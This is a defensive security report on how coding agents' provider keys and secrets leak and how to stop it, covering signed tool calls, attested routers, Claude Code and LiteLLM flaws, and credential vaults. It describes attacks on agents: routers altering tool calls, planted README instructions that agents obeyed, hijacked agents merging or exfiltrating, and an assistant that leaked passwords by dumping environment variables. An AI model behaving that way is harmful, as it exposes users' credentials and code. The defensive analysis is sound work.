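None of these local checks can prove that a tool call came from the model, but a digital signature from the provider could. The provider would sign each tool call with a private key, and the agent's machine would check the signature with the matching public key before running the call. A router without the private key couldn't produce a valid signature for an altered call. Email has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sender's domain signs a message so that the recipient can detect changes made in transit.

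Liu and colleagues propose that the signature cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the response ended, and a random number from the client that prevents an attacker from replaying an old response.

Luo and colleagues built a working version, called sign-c. It has a signing component in front of the model and a small program, the shim, beside the agent. Signing the exact bytes of a response would cause false alarms, because honest routers often reorder fields or change spacing. So sign-c first reduces the response to a standard form that contains only the tool calls, in order, and the reason the response ended. It then signs

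b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s identifies the session, t is the turn, q is the request and c is the part of the response that determines what the agent will do. The function κ puts each into the standard form, and H is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. The shim calculates b from what it has received and runs the tool call only if the result matches the signed value. Including the session and turn keeps a router from reusing a signed call from elsewhere, and including the request ties the call to the question the agent asked.

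A router could try to remove the signature and claim that the provider doesn't sign its responses. To prevent this, the shim needs to know in advance which providers sign and what their public keys are. It can have this information built in or fetch it from the provider's own website, but it must not get it through the router. In tests on new-api, one of the programs behind the free routers, sign-c rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and it added 0.0167% to the response time.

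The basic signature doesn't cover the model's prose, so a router could change the explanation that a developer reads before approving a call. It could perhaps also insert an instruction in the prose. The agent sends earlier responses back to the model as part of the conversation, so this would be ordinary prompt injection.

Signatures also don't protect secrets. If the agent has read a password, the router receives it in the next request, before the provider has anything to sign. Luo and colleagues offer a second, optional layer that encrypts the message between the shim and the signing component, and leaves readable only what the router needs to forward it. This layer hides secrets in the message but, like the signatures, needs the provider's cooperation.

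No major provider offered signatures of this kind as of September 2026. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks. Google signs the reasoning and tool calls of Gemini 3 models, and its servers can reject a request that lacks a required signature. Ansari found no such signatures at OpenAI or Bedrock.

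Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's and Google's signatures. The companies' servers check them when the agent sends the signed material back in a later request, but by then the harness has already run the tool call. A router could also give the agent an altered call and restore the original before the next request reached the provider.

At least one small provider goes further. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* says that every response from its EigenAI service carries a signature covering the model, the prompt and the output, which the customer can check. A common standard might persuade other providers to do the same. Flores (2026) proposed one in August in *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register*, an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit for discussion and which has no official standing. Flores is also concerned with a more ordinary fraud, in which a router uses a cheaper model than the one the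 customer paid for.

### Routers sealed in attested hardware

Another approach changes the router and leaves the provider alone. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that the machine's owner can't read or modify. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, used this in June to build AEGIS, a router whose operator never sees the messages it carries. It works as follows:

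1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that handles messages, and records each release in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. The customer reviews the code, or has a coding agent review it, then builds it and saves the fingerprint of the result.
3. When a session starts, a small program on the customer's machine asks the enclave for an attestation. This has to contain the saved fingerprint, a fresh random number and the certificate of the current connection.
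4. If anything doesn't match, the program sends nothing. Otherwise the agent's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.
5. The operator's ordinary software chooses an account and supplies the provider's key, but it can't see the message. The enclave takes the provider's address from a fixed list, so the operator can't redirect the message to a server of its own.
6. The enclave passes the request and the response on without changing them, and reports only usage figures for billing.

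The order of these steps matters for secrets. Other routers also use enclaves, but according to Xie and colleagues, their customers can verify the enclave only after sending the message. If the check fails, any secret in the message has already been sent.

Xie and colleagues found that all the attacks from *Your Agent Is Mine* succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a 4 MB one, usually much less than the model takes to respond. The code that handles messages is 851 lines long, short enough to make the review in step 2 realistic. When the researchers planted ten faults in the code, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the two faults Codex missed gave the operator's machine control over the model named in the request, so a customer who relied on Codex alone could have accepted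 a router with that fault.

An attestation proves which program is running, but the customer still has to judge whether to trust that program. AEGIS doesn't hide the size and timing of messages. Researchers have used these patterns to reconstruct some text from streamed responses, and a router's operator is well placed to do the same. The design doesn't address physical attacks on the processor. The key for the model provider belongs to the operator in this design, and the operator still handles it.

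| Measure | Stops altered tool calls | Hides secrets in messages from the router | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Some of them | No | The developer |
| Signed tool calls | Yes | No | The provider and the developer |
| Signed tool calls and encrypted messages | Yes | Yes | The provider and the developer |
| Attested router | Yes | Yes | The router's operator and the developer |
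| Direct connection to the provider | Yes, with no router to alter them | Yes, with no router to read them | The developer |

AEGIS is the more practical of the two research designs because it can work with today's providers. Dishonest operators have no reason to adopt it, but customers could refuse to use a router that doesn't offer an attestation. The enclave protects messages only as far as the next service, so every router in a chain needs its own enclave, and the prototype doesn't yet support this.

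For now, connecting directly to the provider is the safest choice where possible. A team that needs a router's features can host its own, which removes the outside operator, though flaws in router software such as LiteLLM can still expose the provider keys it stores. Teams that must use someone else's router should pick an operator they can identify and hold to a contract, and never run an agent on auto-approval through it. A sandbox limits what a command altered by the router can reach, and a vault can keep secrets out of the messages. If a team stops trusting a router, it should replace every key that has passed through it, because copying a key leaves no trace in the traffic.

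## Provider keys sent to the wrong address: Claude Code settings and LiteLLM

A team that connects directly to its model provider, or hosts its own router, doesn't have to trust an outside operator, but its software still attaches a provider key to every request. An attacker who can change where the request goes, or change the code that sends it, can get the key without misleading a model.

### A repository that redirected Claude Code

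Claude Code reads settings from a project file, `.claude/settings.json`, so that everyone working on the project shares a configuration. The file can set environment variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address where Claude Code sends its requests. This is normally Anthropic's own.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe a flaw in this arrangement. The two researchers, from the security company Check Point, had set the variable to a proxy on their own machine so that they could watch Claude Code's traffic. They saw several requests go out before they could answer the question of whether they trusted the folder. Each request had their full API key in a header. An attack would run as follows:

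1. The attacker gets a settings file with the address of their own server into a repository, for instance through a pull request or by publishing a useful-looking project.
2. A developer clones the repository and starts Claude Code in it.
3. Claude Code reads the file and adopts the attacker's address.
4. Claude Code sends its first requests there, with the developer's key, the names of files in the project and recent commit messages.
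5. The developer answers the question about trust. Even if the answer is no, the attacker already has the key.

Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 28 December by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it sends any request. Anthropic published an advisory on 21 January 2026, and the researchers published their account on 25 February. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) lists all versions before 2.0.65 as affected. In the advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-jh7p-qr78-84p7* (2026), Anthropic advised people who update manually to install the latest version, because everyone else had already received the fix automatically.

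The same researchers had earlier found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-59536. A project's settings file could approve the project's MCP servers in advance, and Claude Code then ran their start-up commands before the user had answered the prompt. Anthropic's September 2025 fix covered only MCP servers, and Check Point reported the key leak five weeks later. The December fix is broader because it delays all network requests, whatever the settings file contains.

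A thief with a stolen Anthropic key can run models at the owner's expense and also access files in the key's workspace, an area of Anthropic's platform that a team's developers can share. Anthropic doesn't allow downloads of uploaded files, but it does allow downloads of files that Claude creates, so Donenfeld and Vanunu had Claude copy an uploaded file and then downloaded the copy. A thief could also delete the team's files or fill its 100 GB of storage. The Hacker News (2026) reports a severity score of 5.3 (medium) for the flaw, which seems low given that a stolen key can expose a whole team's files.

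The fix doesn't tell users where their key will go. Backslash Security points out that Claude Code can still take the address from a committed settings file or from the machine's environment, and that it doesn't show a second prompt about the destination. The attacker's server could forward each request to Anthropic and return the real answer, so the developer would notice nothing. The attacker would then be in the same position as a malicious commercial router.

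Teams can have a legitimate reason to use this setting, such as sending all their developers' requests to the team's own router. A harness could still show the user an unfamiliar address and ask about it separately, or accept an address only from settings that the repository can't change.

### LiteLLM users who could redirect the router

LiteLLM is a router that holds a whole team's provider keys. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that each user or program identifies itself to the router with a virtual key. The router then forwards the request with the real provider key, so an agent needs only a virtual key.

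A request to LiteLLM can also contain parameters that change how the router handles it, including the provider's address. Someone with their own model server and key might need to set this address, but the router must not send the team's key there. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024), a user of version 1.38.10 could put their own domain in a request and receive the team's OpenAI key. Miggo's *CVE-2024-6587* describes the fix, in version 1.44.8, as a check for the address parameter in the request body.

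CVE-2026-84377, published on 2 September 2026, describes another leak of the same kind. By then LiteLLM was checking requests for a longer list of sensitive parameters, but any authenticated user could still make the router send its provider keys to a server of their choice. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) attributes this to two faults.

The list of forbidden parameters was incomplete. A user can change the destination without using the obvious address parameter, for example by supplying a list of models or fallback services, or by naming one of the router's stored credentials.

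The check could also miss a parameter that it would have caught at the top level of a request, because LiteLLM accepted the same values in nested fields, in paths and in web forms that use brackets in field names to show nesting. When that happened, LiteLLM used the attacker's address without first removing the team's key.

LiteLLM's developers would have to extend the list every time they added a parameter or a new way to write one, so it would be safer to accept only parameters known to be harmless. Better still, the router could store each key with the address it belongs to and compare that address with the real destination just before sending. This would work no matter how the attacker's address got into the request.

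LiteLLM fixed the flaw in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) also lists patched releases for other version lines. It rates the flaw 6.5 (medium), recommends upgrading "when convenient", and reports no evidence of exploitation as of 1 December 2026.

That advice is too relaxed for a router that serves coding agents. An attacker who steals a virtual key from a hijacked agent and can reach the router counts as an authenticated user. The score also leaves out damage outside LiteLLM, although stolen provider keys work directly at the providers. If the scorers had counted that damage, the standard formula would have given 7.7 (high). SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* adds that the same flaw let users reach internal services through the router. A stolen provider key still works after an upgrade, so a team that ran an affected version with users it doesn't fully trust should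 also replace its provider keys.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

In March 2026 attackers published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. They were able to do this because Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code, had been taken over.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the maintainers' explanation. LiteLLM's build system installed the scanner Trivy without pinning it to a known version, so it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The compromised scanner could therefore read those credentials, which a scan doesn't need. The attackers used them to upload packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main repository.

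Early reports gave a different cause. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) at first described a suspected break-in to a maintainer's PyPI account, and the Linux news site LWN reported that one developer's PyPI credentials had been stolen. The explanations are compatible if the stolen token belonged to that developer's account. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

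The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 also ran its code whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

Both versions searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens. Willison (2026) lists the files they looked for, including shell histories and cryptocurrency wallets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. A coding agent's provider key would usually be among the environment variables.

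Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures support the longer period, because LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or only about 68,000 across all versions in 40 minutes. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded it until 16:00 UTC may be affected, so a check of one's own machines needs to cover an even longer period.

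PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the latest. Some people got LiteLLM only as a dependency of another package. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, lists OpenHands, a coding agent, among the projects that could install it this way. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it used pinned dependencies.

Much less is known about the victims. According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of firms affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ had already claimed to have Mercor's data, and it released a sample. Nobody has explained how Lapsus$ got the data from an attack linked to a different group, TeamPCP, according to SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security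 incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

In August the security company CloudSEK reported on about 434,000 files that it believes the attackers captured. Based on these files, more than 2,500 organisations may have been exposed, though The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stresses that this isn't a count of victims. According to SOCRadar, the attackers collected data over five days, starting with the compromise of Trivy and ending with the malicious LiteLLM releases. So some of these organisations may have been exposed through Trivy without installing LiteLLM.

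LiteLLM rebuilt its release system, with separate environments for each stage and signed container images. Attackers compromised it again on 21 October 2026. This time, LiteLLM reports, its own system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, to PyPI and its container registries. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have revealed the attack. Users of the public container image, who had been safe in March, were exposed if they pulled the new version. Earlier versions and the private release for enterprise customers were not affected.

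### Fewer copies of each key, but one place to steal them all

Suppose a team has 20 automated jobs that each use three providers. The table compares giving every job its own copies of the provider keys with running one router.

| | Provider keys in each job | One self-hosted router |
|---|---|---|
| Places that hold a provider key | 60 | 3 keys in one place |
| Loss if one job leaks its credentials | Up to three provider keys | One virtual key |
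| Loss if an attacker takes over the router | No router to attack | All three provider keys, and the prompts and responses of all 20 jobs |
| Spending limits | Set at each provider | Also set on the router, for each job |
| Upkeep | Replacing keys in many places | Keeping the router patched and out of strangers' reach |

The router protects well against attacks that steal a key from a runner, because the thief gets only a virtual key. The team can restrict that key to certain models and a small budget, and revoke it without disturbing other jobs. This protection depends on the router enforcing its own rules, and CVE-2026-84377 let users bypass them.

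Obsidian found a chain of three flaws in LiteLLM that let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. The first flaw was that LiteLLM let users choose which functions their new virtual key could use, without checking whether they were allowed to use those functions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a takeover would expose every provider key, the secrets that decrypt stored credentials, and all prompts and responses. Obsidian rated the chain 9.9 out of 10 for severity. LiteLLM completed the fix in version 1.83.14, released on 2 May.

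LiteLLM disclosed several other flaws in 2026, including one in the code that verifies callers' keys and another that could expose management functions to people without a key. In March it fixed a bug that could copy API keys into logs. A team that hosts a router takes on a lot of patching, as these flaws show. They don't show that LiteLLM is less secure than other routers, because the company had hired auditors and started paying outsiders to report flaws, and researchers may not have examined its competitors as closely.

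LiteLLM now plans to send fixes for the most severe flaws to organisations through a private registry before publishing them, because attackers with AI agents can quickly work out a flaw from a public patch. Teams that rely on the public releases would get those fixes later.

Ordinary router failures can also raise costs. In July 2026, two LiteLLM versions stopped Claude Code from reusing cached prompts on Amazon Bedrock, and affected teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold. The agents still gave correct answers, so the problem showed up only in the bill and the cache statistics.

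A self-hosted router is probably worth having for a team with many jobs and several providers, if someone is responsible for patching it. It should be reachable only from the team's own network, so that a stolen virtual key is of little use elsewhere. A small team with one provider and a few jobs gains less from a router. It can get most of the benefit, without an extra server to protect, by creating a separate key for each job and setting a spending limit at the provider.

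### Fixed destinations, pinned versions and separate keys

The machine that holds a provider key should be able to send it only to that provider. An egress allowlist on a developer's machine would have blocked the redirected Claude Code requests, and one on a LiteLLM server would have blocked the use of CVE-2026-84377 to reach an attacker's server. Entries should be exact, because if a team allows a cloud company's whole domain, an attacker may be able to rent a server under it.

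An allowlist would also have stopped the March malware from contacting its look-alike domain. But SOCRadar advises victims to search for GitHub repositories with particular names, so the attackers apparently used GitHub too, and many build machines need access to it.

Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend that developers inspect a project's `.claude` and `.vscode` folders before opening it. Reviewers should treat a change to the provider's address in those folders like a change to code.

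PyPI recommends pinning dependencies with a lock file, which records each package's version number and a hash of its contents. The installer then rejects any package whose contents don't match the hash. A list of version numbers alone doesn't protect against a changed file. Build tools also need pinning, since the March attack began with an unpinned scanner. For GitHub Actions, PyPI advises pinning to a commit hash because whoever controls a repository can move its version tags.

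A lock file doesn't help on the day a team updates it. PyPI therefore also suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. Three days would have been more than enough in March, when PyPI quarantined the packages within hours. A cooldown works only if someone else finds the malware first. In March, users reported it, so if everyone waited, PyPI would depend on the researchers who scan new releases.

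Pinning can also keep a team on a vulnerable version. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later verified release. Version 1.82.6 had no malware but did have the key verification flaw, which LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.7. Teams should exempt security fixes from the cooldown, as the update tools Dependabot and Renovate do by default, and check pinned versions against new advisories.

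Each project should have its own key, so that a leaked key gives access to as little as possible. With Anthropic, each project also needs its own workspace, because any key in a workspace gives access to the files stored there. A team that uses a router can run a second one for agents that read text from strangers, with its own provider keys and a low spending limit. An attacker who broke into the second router would not get the team's other keys. Publishing credentials should be available only to a job that does nothing but publish, so that a scanner or a test can't read them.

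Uninstalling a malicious package doesn't protect keys it has already stolen. LiteLLM told anyone who had run the March versions to treat every credential on the machine as stolen, including SSH keys and database passwords. A team can replace its keys much faster if it has already recorded which ones each machine holds.

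## Keeping secrets out of prompts, logs and the agent's environment

Keys also leak during ordinary work, without any attacker. A developer may paste a key into a chat so that an agent can test a connection, or an agent may print every environment variable while it looks for a missing setting. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported one such case on 22 November. A coding assistant doing a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. TechRadar filed the article under NordLayer, a security company, so the account may come from a vendor with a product to sell. But programmers often print the environment when they debug, so it is plausible that agents do too.

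An agent looking for a missing setting rarely needs the values of environment variables. It can list their names, or check whether one is set, without putting a password in the context.

### How one pasted key becomes many

Kenney and colleagues, who work for the company Corvic AI, describe the exposure of a credential as a chain of five stages:

1. **Introduction:** a message, source file, tool definition or MCP server's configuration contains a reusable secret.
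2. **Propagation:** the context, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages duplicate it.
3. **Trigger:** prompt injection, a malicious tool result or an ordinary model error causes someone or something to disclose or misuse it.
4. **Execution:** the credential's permissions allow an action such as reading data, deleting files or buying computation.
5. **Persistence:** a long-lived credential keeps working outside the agent and the session it leaked from.

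When a developer pastes a provider key into a chat with a coding agent, the harness resends the key to the provider with every later request and may save the conversation on disk so that the developer can resume it. If the agent writes the key into a test script, the next commit may publish it, and if the script fails, the error message may copy the key into a log. An agent with a memory feature may also store the key for later sessions, where an attacker's instructions could retrieve it weeks later.

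An employer can hold further copies. Anthropic's Compliance API lets companies review how their staff use Claude. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts of Claude Code sessions from users' own machines remain available through that API for six years unless the company has set a different period.

Deleting the original message removes few of these copies, so the developer has to replace the key. Kenney and colleagues argue that a team can prevent introduction and propagation completely by never letting the agent have a reusable secret. Execution and persistence need other controls, such as narrow permissions and expiry dates.

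### What the model providers keep

The provider's servers hold copies that the customer can't inspect. The table gives the main terms for API traffic in late 2026. Its sources are Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, OpenAI, and, for Google's two services, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Google Cloud.

| Service | Ordinary prompts and responses | Copies that can last longer | Zero retention |
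|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content, up to two years; uploaded files, until deleted or expired | By agreement, with restrictions for the Fable and Mythos models |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs | Stored conversations and uploaded files, until deleted | With OpenAI's approval |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | Uploaded files, until deleted or expired | With Google's approval, for each project |
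| Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days; all traffic to Claude Fable and Mythos, up to 30 days | Not specified | On request, but perhaps not for Fable and Mythos |

Anthropic says in its technical documentation that it does not retain API conversations by default, except for its strongest models, but on its privacy page it promises to delete them within 30 days. A team should plan for conversations to be kept for up to 30 days.

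For those strongest models, Anthropic has required 30-day retention on every platform since 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt. By default no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can read it if automated systems flag it. A log records each access.

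In August, OpenAI instead began testing automated safety checks that send the company only a narrow warning signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since announced monitoring that runs on prompts and responses stored in the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI also requires storage that the customer controls. Customers who choose these options may therefore have to protect the stored prompts themselves, including any secrets in them.

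Zero retention also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under a zero-retention agreement. Data that an agent sends to an outside MCP server through OpenAI's service falls under the server operator's policies. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* says that prompts using its search feature are stored on Google's servers for 30 days, and that customers can't turn off this storage.

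The provider's copy is probably among the safer ones, because few people can read it, whereas anyone can read a comment on a public pull request. But a provider key normally works until someone deletes it, so it will usually outlast all these retention periods.

### Leaked AI keys in public code

GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, published the newest large measurement of leaked keys in March 2026. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in public GitHub commits during 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Leaked secrets of all kinds rose 34% to 28.65 million.

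Public commits grew by about 43% over the same period, so the number of leaked secrets per commit fell by about 6%, but for AI services it rose by about 27%. Leaks of AI keys therefore grew faster than public commits, which may be largely because many more people now have such keys. GitGuardian adds that keys from newer vendors are more likely to get past GitHub's push protection, which blocks commits containing secrets it recognises.

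These counts depend on the detector. Kenney and colleagues cite the previous edition's count of 23.8 million secrets in 2024. The new edition's count for the same year is about 21 million, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). A detected secret may also be a duplicate or a key that no longer works.

GitGuardian found that commits written with AI assistance leaked secrets about twice as often as others, with rates of 3.2% for Claude Code commits and 1.5% for the baseline (daily.dev, 2026). This doesn't show that the agent caused the difference. Agents may make larger commits, or people may use them more for new projects that connect to many services. Either way, a team that adopts coding agents should expect more leaks per commit and scan for secrets before publishing.

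People with sensitive jobs make the same mistakes. Krebs on Security's *Tag Archives* records that an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency leaked a key for xAI, a model provider, in July 2025. In May 2026 a contractor for the US cybersecurity agency CISA was found to have exposed keys to several highly privileged government cloud accounts in a public repository.

### How a vault adds a secret to a request

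Corvic sells a vault, and Kenney and colleagues describe how it handles a request:

1. An administrator creates a connector, a record that contains the secret, the one host it is for, and the header in which that host expects it.
2. The agent's code receives the connector's name but not the secret.
3. The code sends a request to the service without any credential.
4. A trusted component outside the code's reach adds the secret if the request is going to the connector's host. It adds nothing to requests for other hosts.
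5. The service processes the request as usual and returns its answer to the agent.

The agent can therefore use GitHub without being able to print, log or remember a GitHub token.

On 27 September 2026 the researchers tested this from inside the sandbox, with the access an agent's code would have. They ran two experiments, one with only a GitHub connector and the other with only a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Before each run they wrote down what every probe should find. The table shows the main checks.

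| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | 20 variables, none with a suspicious name or a recognisable secret |
| Linux's file of the process's environment | Readable, but contained no recognisable secret |
| 12 common locations for credential files, and folders where systems mount secrets | Nothing found |
| The GitHub request, as the code prepared it | No authorisation header |
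| Three echo services, which send back whatever request they receive | No credential in the reply |
| OpenAI's API, which neither connector was for | Rejected for missing authentication |
| Addresses where cloud machines can collect their own credentials | No answer within six seconds |
| GitHub's API, with the GitHub connector | Accepted as an authenticated user |

All 16 probes gave the expected result. The successful GitHub request was a positive control, which showed that the vault could authenticate a request. The requests to the echo services and OpenAI were negative controls, to check that the vault didn't send the credential anywhere else. The negative controls alone would not have been enough, because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

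The FRED connector failed because it was configured to send the key in a header. FRED requires the key in the web address, so it rejected the request. The researchers scored this separately from the 16 security probes. No secret leaked, but the failure shows that a vault can store a key securely and still use it incorrectly. Keys in web addresses also need extra care because servers and proxies often log the full address.

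The broken connector also weakens the evidence from the FRED experiment. No request to FRED succeeded, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the vault was adding FRED's key to anything. The key may have been absent from the echo services only because the vault never added it. The GitHub experiment provides stronger evidence because the credential worked on GitHub and did not appear elsewhere.

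Corvic tested its own product, in its own account, with a small set of probes that its researchers chose. They say the sample is not enough to estimate a failure rate and that the study isn't a certification. They searched for secrets by pattern, so they could have missed one in an unfamiliar format. They also didn't test what happens when an approved host redirects a request to another host, or when an attacker changes which machine the approved name points to. An independent test should start with those two cases, because the vault's main protection is that it sends the secret to only one host.

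### What a hijacked agent can still do

The vault protects the secret but not the account it gives access to. If a review agent uses a GitHub connector whose token can merge changes, an attacker who hijacks the agent can have it merge a malicious pull request. The request goes to the approved host, so the vault adds the token and GitHub accepts it. The attacker could also have the agent publish private code, as Levi's team did with GitHub's own agent workflows.

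Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats with and without the vault. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the highest possible score is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
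| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Secret sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Secret found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |

These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They rightly left excessive permissions at 15, because a vault doesn't reduce what a token can do at GitHub, and a token with write access is nearly as dangerous as before. The drop for prompt injection, from 25 to 12, seems generous, because the agent is just as easy to hijack and can still do anything the token allows.

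The researchers recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and a fixed check outside the model that covers each request's host, method and path. A review agent could then read a pull request and post a comment, but a request to merge would fail even if the stored token allowed it. The researchers also recommend human approval for actions such as deletion, publication and bulk export.

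Like a self-hosted router, a vault gathers secrets in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored for applications on its platform, and advised affected customers to replace them. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure doesn't prove that every secret was stolen or used. But customers had to treat their stored keys as exposed.

### Options for the model provider's key

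The provider's key is harder to remove than a GitHub token, because the harness needs it to call the model at every step. Teams can supply the key in several ways, and can combine them.

| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent could copy | How long the copy works | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in an environment variable | The key | Until someone deletes it | Commands the agent runs may be able to read it |
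| Proxy that adds the key | A placeholder | It never works elsewhere | The agent can still use the model at the owner's expense |
| Separate key for each project | One project's key | Until someone deletes it | More keys to track |
| Spending limit | Whatever it could copy before | Until the limit stops it | A thief can use up the team's budget |
| Short-lived identity token | A temporary token | At Anthropic, a minute to a day | Code in the running job can request another |

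**Environment variables** are the usual choice for storing keys because they need no extra software. They keep the key out of source code, but an agent with a shell can still read it, as the attacks on Gemini and Copilot showed. A file on the same machine is no safer. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in README files that told an agent to send out a private file. A commercial agent that operates a computer complied in up to 85% of runs. None of the 15 participants in a user study detected the instructions. The researchers targeted personal data, but the same kind of instructions could target a file of keys.

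**A proxy that adds the model provider's key** to requests works like a vault. In its secure deployment guidance, Anthropic recommends running the proxy outside the agent's sandbox and describes two ways to connect Claude Code to it.

The simpler way is to set Claude Code's provider address to the proxy, which receives ordinary requests, adds the key and forwards them to Anthropic. This covers only requests to the model. The hostile repository that redirected Claude Code changed the same setting. If an attacker changed it here, they would still receive the prompts, but not the key, because Claude Code wouldn't have it.

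The other way is to send all the agent's web traffic through the proxy. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to add a key, so the agent's machine must trust a certificate the team created. Some programs also ignore the usual proxy settings and try to connect directly. Decryption also makes the egress allowlist harder to evade. Without it, the proxy relies on the host name the program supplies, and hostile code may be able to reach a different host under an approved name.

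Docker's sandboxes for local agents include a proxy of this kind. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the agent has only a placeholder, while the real key stays in the host computer's password store. The proxy adds the key to encrypted requests to listed hosts. On Linux machines without a password store, the key is stored in an ordinary file, which the team needs to keep out of folders shared with the sandbox.

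A service may send a key back, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. For secrets that users set up themselves, Docker's proxy searches the reply and masks the secret, including some common encodings of it. Docker warns that this can miss some secrets, such as one that the service has split across several fields.

The proxy must run where the agent can't read the key from the proxy's process. Even then, a hijacked agent can send as many requests through the proxy as the provider accepts, so the team also needs a spending limit.

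**Separate keys** for each project help a team find the source of a leak and shut off one project without stopping the others. They limit the cost of a leak only if each project also has its own spending limit. Anthropic offers spending limits for workspaces, and Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes the same option. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that a limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including Claude Code sessions where a developer signs in with an Anthropic account. The organisation's overall limit covers that usage. It is safer to keep projects out of the default workspace and set both workspace and organisation limits.

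**Short-lived identity tokens** remove the need for a stored key. The job proves its identity through OpenID Connect, as a release job does with npm, and the provider returns a temporary token. With Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, this token lasts one hour by default. Administrators can set the lifetime from one minute to one day, and the setup wizard suggests ten minutes. By default, Anthropic also accepts each identity token only once, so an attacker can't reuse one that the job has already exchanged.

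*Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange for the OpenAI API and a beta version for Codex. OpenAI also lets administrators give the temporary token fewer permissions than the account behind it. By default, Anthropic's token has the same access as an ordinary workspace key, so its main advantage is that it expires.

The rule that decides which jobs can get a token needs to be narrow. If it accepts every branch of a repository, an attacker who can push a branch can run a job on it and get a token. Attackers got cloud access in much the same way in the October campaign that Wiz described. OpenAI's example avoids this by accepting only jobs from the main branch.

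A team can also switch to identity tokens and still be using its old API key. If both are present, Anthropic's software uses the API key in the environment, so a forgotten variable keeps the old key in use without any warning. Codex uses the identity token. In both cases the team still has to delete the old key at the provider.

Identity tokens suit CI workflows and cloud servers better than laptops, which often have no identity service to issue the tokens. Anthropic's *Authentication* still suggests API keys for local development. On a laptop, a proxy and a low spending limit are probably the best combination.

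### What a stolen key could cost

A thief can spend only as fast as the provider's rate limits allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. On Scale, the highest of Anthropic's standard usage tiers, an organisation can send this model 4 million input tokens and receive 800,000 output tokens each minute. At full speed, the cost per minute is

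4 × $8 + 0.8 × $40 = $64

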